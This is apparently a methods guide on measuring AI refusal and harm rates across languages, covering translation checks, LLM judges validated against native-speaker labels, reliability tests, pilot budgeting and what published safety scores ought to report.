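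*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the October 2026 study of retrieval tools, measured how often models agreed to open a web page for a harmful request. After the main experiment, a second model retranslated all 296 requests into Hindi and Igbo to test whether the results depended on the translator. With the first translations, four closed models opened the page 34.2 percentage points more often in Igbo than in English. With the second, the increase was 29.7 points. In Hindi, it fell from 4.3 points to 1.0. Changing the translator reduced both increases by three to five points, which is a small share of the Igbo increase but most of the Hindi one.

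The test's main weakness is that two translators can make the same mistake. Both translators in that study were small OpenAI models, so they may well make similar errors. If the results differ, the test doesn't show which translation is better, but it produces a short list of prompts for a native speaker to check.

A designer with only one translation can repeat the analysis without the requests whose translations are doubtful. In the same study, GPT-4.1 accepted 93.9% of the Igbo translations, GPT-4o accepted 86.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, under a stricter standard, accepted 74.0%. Keeping only the 202 requests that all three accepted reduced the average gap across ten models from 27.5 to 23.3 points. This check relies on the models' knowledge of Igbo, and the discarded requests may differ from the rest in ways other than translation quality.

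### A round trip back into English

The second test for translation faults gives the model only English prompts. One translator puts each prompt into Somali, another translates it back into English, and the model receives the result. If the model refuses 92% of the original prompts and 85% of the back-translated ones, the round trip has changed the requests enough to lower the refusal rate by seven points. Because both sets of prompts are in English, the drop can't be due to the model's or the judge's poor Somali.

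The seven points are only a rough guide to the damage in the Somali prompts. Translating back into English may have introduced some of the errors, in which case the test overstates the problem. The test can also miss errors, because the back-translation can be fluent even when the Somali is faulty, and a language model may reproduce the original wording from memory if the English prompts are public. A large drop is therefore a good reason to inspect the translations, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that they are sound.

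### The same answers in two languages

To test the judge, the designer can machine-translate the model's Somali answers into English and have the judge label both versions. The answers are the same, so if the judge labels more of them as refusals in one version, its labels depend on the language.

The tool-use study did this with harm labels. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. GPT-4o then scored English translations of the same answers by NLLB, an open translation model. The samples contained roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so the rates below are not the models' overall harm rates.

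| Answers | Number | Same label in both versions | Harmful, original | Harmful, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo requests | 163 | 72.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Swahili requests | 148 | 83.1% | 51.4% | 58.8% |
| Lao requests | 75 | 82.7% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| Haitian Creole requests | 76 | 94.7% | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| English requests, Igbo answers required | 169 | 85.8% | 47.9% | 57.4% |
| English requests, Swahili answers required | 171 | 90.1% | 49.7% | 49.1% |

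The increases in both Igbo rows and the first Swahili row were statistically significant after a Holm correction. GPT-4o may have missed harm in the original answers, or the translations may have made vague text sound more definite.

A second translation program, from Microsoft, helps separate these explanations. On a smaller sample of answers to Igbo requests, GPT-4o gave the NLLB and Microsoft translations the same label only 72.6% of the time, no more often than it gave the Igbo original and the Microsoft translation the same label. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from the translation programs. Many of the cases were also borderline. When only scores of 4 or 5 counted as harmful, the labels for the original Igbo and Swahili answers matched those for their NLLB translations about 90% to 95% of the time.

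Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as a second judge, judged answers in the four lower-resource languages without translation and labeled fewer of them as harmful than GPT-4o did. This suggests that GPT-4o overcounts harm, but the Igbo translations suggest that it undercounts it. The study has no native-speaker labels for any of these four languages, so it can't show whether GPT-4o's counts are too high or too low.

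In the study, changing how answers were judged affected individual labels more than the difference between conditions. When four closed models had to answer in the language of a translated web page instead of English, the harm rate rose by 7.1 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 6.0 points when GPT-4o read English translations of those answers, and 5.4 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge. A designer should recalculate the language gap with each set of labels, since switching judges can change many labels without changing the gap much.

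### Blind labels from native speakers

Only people who know the language can show which labels are right, and they should not see the judge's label or the model's name. Annotators in the joint testing exercise could see both, and Vij and colleagues afterwards recommended blind testing, cross-checks between annotators, and more varied labels for incoherent, off-topic and mixed-language answers.

Labels for unusable answers need care. In one audit in the tool-use study, 51.5% of the harmless Chinese and Hindi answers from small models counted as failures or as deflections that blamed the language. A model may give a generic answer on purpose, and the share fell to 34.5% when generic answers no longer counted as failures. Annotators should therefore be able to mark an answer as generic without guessing the reason for it.

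The choice of answers matters as much as the labels. If a judge calls 81.5% of the Somali answers refusals, a random sample of 100 contains only about 18 of the others, where most of this judge's errors are. It is better to draw 50 answers from each group, spread over the categories, and then weight the results:

corrected refusal rate = judge's refusal share × share of those that people confirm + judge's non-refusal share × share of those that people call refusals

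Suppose native speakers check 50 answers the judge labelled as refusals and 50 it didn't, and find that all of the first group and 24 of the second are refusals. The corrected rate is 0.815 × 1 + 0.185 × 0.48, or about 90%. For a judge with the error rates assumed earlier, the margin of error from human labelling is about 3 points, compared with about 6 for 100 answers chosen at random without using the judge's labels. Neither margin includes the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

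The weights are essential because the unweighted average of this sample would be 74%. Spreading the sample over categories also shows whether the judge's errors are concentrated in a few of them, although 50 answers per group are too few to measure the judge's accuracy in each category.

Human annotators make mistakes and apply different standards. In the tool-use study, one native speaker per language scored 400 answers without knowing the model or the condition. Their scores matched GPT-4o's exactly for 85% of the English answers, 81% of the Chinese and 78% of the Hindi. With only one annotator per language, we can't tell how much of that difference comes from GPT-4o and how much from the annotators. At least two people per language should label some of the same answers.

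### Random halves of large categories

The designer can check whether the categories have enough prompts by splitting each large category in half at random, ranking the categories by refusal rate in each half, and comparing the two rankings. A program repeats this about a thousand times. If the order often changes between the halves, the differences between categories are too small to rank the categories with that many prompts.

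Suppose the true refusal rates are 90% for bread and 80% for pastry. With 15 prompts from each, pastry has the higher observed rate 15% of the time, and the two tie 16% of the time. With 100 prompts from each, pastry has the higher observed rate only about 2% of the time.

Halving makes the full benchmark look less reliable than it is, because each half has fewer prompts. The standard correction, called the Spearman–Brown formula, is

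estimated reliability of the full categories = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the halves' refusal rates. A correlation of 0.5 between halves becomes 0.67 for the full categories. To rank language gaps instead of refusal rates, the designer must put the same prompts in the same half in both languages.

Prompts from one template should also stay in the same half. Otherwise, near-copies in both halves make the order look more stable than it is. The test can't detect a bad translator or judge, because the same errors affect both halves. Categories with almost equal true rates will keep changing places however many prompts they have, so an unstable order isn't always a fault.

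### A pilot with 300 prompts and five languages

These tests can share most of their data. Suppose a designer has 300 English baking prompts, 25 in each of twelve categories, and wants to compare English with French, Hindi, Swahili and Somali. A pilot for one model could look like this:

| Part | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Translated prompts | 300 prompts × 4 languages × 2 translators | 2,400 |
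| Answers to English originals | 300 × 2 runs | 600 |
| Answers to translations | 2,400 × 2 runs | 4,800 |
| Answers to round-trip prompts | 300 × 4 languages × 1 run | 1,200 |
| Judge labels | 6,600 answers × 2 judges | 13,200 |
| Judge labels on translated answers | 1,200 answers × 2 judges | 2,400 |
| Human labels | 140 × 5 languages | 700 |

The round-trip prompts and the 1,200 answers that the judges read again in English come from the first translation. The human labels cover 100 answers per language, chosen by judge label as above, and a second person relabels 40 of them. If the judge labels fewer than 50 English answers as non-refusals, people check all of those and use the remaining labels on refusals.

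Each comparison estimates a different effect:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| First run and second run | Changes that happen without any change to the test |
| First translation and second translation | How far the result depends on the translator |
| English originals and round-trip prompts | The effect of altered meaning |
| First judge and second judge | How far the result depends on the judge |
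| Original answers and translated answers | The effect of the language the judge reads |
| Judge and native speakers | The judge's errors in each language |
| Random halves of categories | Whether 25 prompts are enough to rank categories |

Paying people is likely to cost more than running programs, since Al Sahili and colleagues spent only about $97 on translations into eleven languages. The pilot therefore uses programs freely and saves human labels for the answers where they add the most information.

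The invented results below show how a designer can use the pilot to allocate the rest of the budget. All figures are in percentage points and, except in the second row, are based on the first translation.

| | French | Hindi | Swahili | Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from English, first translation | 3 | 12 | 15 | 22 |
| Gap from English, second translation | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Drop in refusals after the round trip | 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
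| Gap when the judge reads translated answers | 3 | 11 | 6 | 21 |
| Gap after correction with human labels | 3 | 12 | 5 | 19 |

If 10% of the labels differ between two translations, the difference between their refusal rates has a standard error of about 1.8 points with one run. Chance could easily explain the one- or two-point differences in French, Swahili and Somali, but not the eight-point difference in Hindi. The round trip also suggests a translation problem in Hindi, so a native speaker should inspect the prompts whose labels changed and correct the faulty ones.

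Most of the Swahili gap disappears when the judge reads English or when people correct its labels. The money should go to more human labels or a better judge, because 1,000 new Swahili prompts would only measure the judge's error more precisely. The French gap is too small to distinguish from chance with 300 prompts, and only more prompts can show whether it is real.

The Somali gap remains in every test. A designer could use more prompts to find which categories it affects, and matched harmless prompts to check whether the model recognizes harm or just writes poor Somali. The designer can also ask the model to summarize each harmful request in English. In the tool-use study, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages. Larger and closed models identified the goal of 60.1% to 94.7%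 of the same lower-resource requests, so bad translation can't explain most of the small models' failures.

A pilot of this size can find large problems but can't rule out small ones. Agreement between two translators, or between two judges, is weak evidence of what a third would do. Twenty-five prompts per category are too few to justify publishing a separate rate for each category and language. Any category or language that looked extreme needs retesting with new prompts.

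### How published studies check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review by Doğruöz and colleagues, shows how often researchers skip the human labels. The reviewers searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-technology papers, and found 650 papers that mention language models as judges. Of these, 49 also mention multilingual work or low-resource languages. In 33 of the 49, a language model evaluated other output.

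Of these 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did neither. Some of the 23 checked only the easiest language, so fewer than 23 judges were properly validated. One paper built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Fifteen papers used judges from a single model family, which was GPT in ten of them.

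Only four of the papers concern safety or toxicity, and three of those include no check of the judge. All three evaluate replies to hate speech, not refusals, so they are a small and indirect sample of the field. The search also stopped in November 2025 and covered only one archive, so it missed most 2026 studies of refusals.

The review ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers. It asks whether the authors:

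- considered other metrics and the risks of using a judge in their field, and tried more than one judge
- validated the judge, and its general ability, in every language they used it for
- gave confidence estimates and collected some human evaluations for each language
- allowed for disagreement between annotators, and described how they chose them and how well they know the language
- considered cultural bias and other questions of representation

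The checklist would catch the dialogue judge that was tested only in English. But it has no questions about how many answers people labelled, how the authors chose those answers or whether the annotators could see the judge's labels. It also has no questions about prompt translation, so a refusal benchmark could pass with badly translated prompts.

### What Anthropic and MLCommons publish

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests, with a margin of 0.73 points. With the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service, the figure was 99.53%. Anthropic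 has since replaced both models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

These rates pool all seven languages, and the section on harmful requests doesn't give a rate for each one. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, 94.67% could mean 99% in six languages and 69% in the seventh. The measure also counts any response that doesn't facilitate the requested harm as harmless, even gibberish, so it isn't a refusal rate. The section doesn't describe how Anthropic translated the prompts or how well its automated grading matches human labels.

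It also gives no prompt counts, and readers can't work them out from the margins. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, they imply about 3,600 independent answers for Fable 5.1 and about 53,000 for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model in the same table, but the larger number could come from more prompts or more runs. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, run without a system prompt, refused 0% of harmless requests. Every other rate in that table has a margin, but this one doesn't, although a Wilson interval would provide one even at 0%.

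MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes the AILuminate safety benchmark, which supplied 400 of the 699 prompts in the joint testing exercise. The consortium released a French version of the benchmark in February 2025. According to MLCommons, no tested model has advance access to the prompts or the evaluator. This makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the translation or the judge on the hidden prompts.

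MLCommons has text benchmarks in English and French and a limited one in Chinese. It is also developing more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, in languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. It writes these prompts for the local culture instead of just translating them, and native speakers check them. In *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), it planned a first release to researchers for summer 2026. For many African languages, MLCommons considers neither the models nor the automated evaluators good enough yet, and it is working with Masakhane, an African research community, to find out which languages are ready. Waiting is sensible because a score from an evaluator that can't read the language would be hard to interpret.

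### What a published score should include

A refusal rate for one language is much easier to interpret if the following information comes with it:

- the numbers of refusals, harmful answers and unusable answers, in total and by category, with intervals and the method used to calculate them
- the English results on the same prompts, with the number refused in only one of the two languages
- who or what translated the prompts, how many prompts were lost or left in English, and the result with a second translation
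- the judge's exact version and instructions, and whether it read the original prompts and answers or translations
- the number of human labels in that language, how the answers were chosen, whether the labelling was blind, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity
- the number of runs, the temperature, the system prompt and any limit on answer length
- the refusal rate on matched harmless prompts
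- how many comparisons the researchers made, and which of them they had planned
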